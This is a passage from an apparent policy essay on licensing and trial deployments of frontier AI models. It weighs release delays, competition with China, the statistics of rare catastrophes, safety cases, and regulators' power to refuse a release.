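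A statute could limit the grounds for refusing a permit to a short list of dangers, and courts could enforce that list, but a later Congress could lengthen it. Loesel's argument is a good reason to start with hacking ability, which officials can test without examining a model's answers about politics. He prefers voluntary testing by CAISI. This gives officials less leverage, but, as Just Security argues, it cannot bind a developer that refuses to take part.

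### Delay and competition with China

OpenAI accepted the limited release of GPT-5.6 but said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to Steptoe. Stout fears that reviews could delay tools that people need to defend themselves. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the strongest security models, but the sample permit would admit only 150 organizations in its first two months.

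This is a serious drawback, though the Mythos trial suggests it is smaller than it appears. Partners and reviewers were finding flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them, so some of what additional users found would only have added to the backlog of unfixed flaws. The regulator could also admit defenders faster than the sample permit does if the first weeks went well.

Slow officials could do more damage than the 60 days themselves. OpenAI's plan would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed its deadline, as Khan explains. That protects developers from delay, but an understaffed agency would then approve models by doing nothing. The sample permit lets a developer go to court instead. A court case could still take weeks, so the regulator would need enough staff from the start.

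Others worry about losing ground to China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that limits on American releases could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. According to Just Security, Trump withdrew his first draft order in May over similar concerns.

The permit restricts deployment, so an American developer could keep training its next model during the trial. But it would lose about two months of wide sales, some of what it would have learned from customers, and perhaps some foreign buyers unwilling to wait. If Chinese competitors were six months behind, for example, two months would be a third of the American lead in the market.

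Chinese developers face delays at home too, because the security assessment that Loesel criticizes comes before a public launch. Foreign customers have had another reason to hesitate over American models since June, when they lost access to Fable overnight. A permit with a fixed term and published grounds for suspension might reassure them more than an immediate release that officials could reverse the next day.

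### When one failure would be too many

Other critics think a trial would allow too much. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes government approval for training a model as well as for releasing it, and that developers make their safety case before development starts. It compares AI with nuclear reactors, which must include features to prevent accidents. Schneier says, "We have no technical mechanisms to verify the integrity of an AI system."

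The statistics support these critics. To be 95 percent confident that a disaster happens less than once in *N* uses, a regulator needs about 3*N* uses without a disaster. If the true rate is one in *N*, a trial of that length will cause about three disasters on average. This is true for any rate, so a longer or larger trial does not help. A regulator therefore cannot responsibly use a trial to measure the frequency of engineered epidemics the way it can measure the frequency of bad scooter parking.

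A trial is therefore appropriate only for harms that society can survive and repair. The sample permit's test before the first day is meant to rule out other harms, and the regulator could also require a safety case at that point. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes growing interest in using safety cases as a basis for deployment decisions.

This works only if testers can recognize the danger. Khan points out that nobody has an accepted way to measure two of the main risks named in OpenAI's proposal, loss of human control and AI that improves itself. For those risks, the regulator would have to judge the developer's reasoning without a reliable test, and it would sometimes refuse a harmless model.

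That is a heavy burden, but it is reasonable when the alternative is to find out by letting the disaster happen. It also requires a regulator with the power to refuse. Anthropic's June proposal would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests, according to Khan, while OpenAI's would require the evaluation but let the developer decide whether to release the model.
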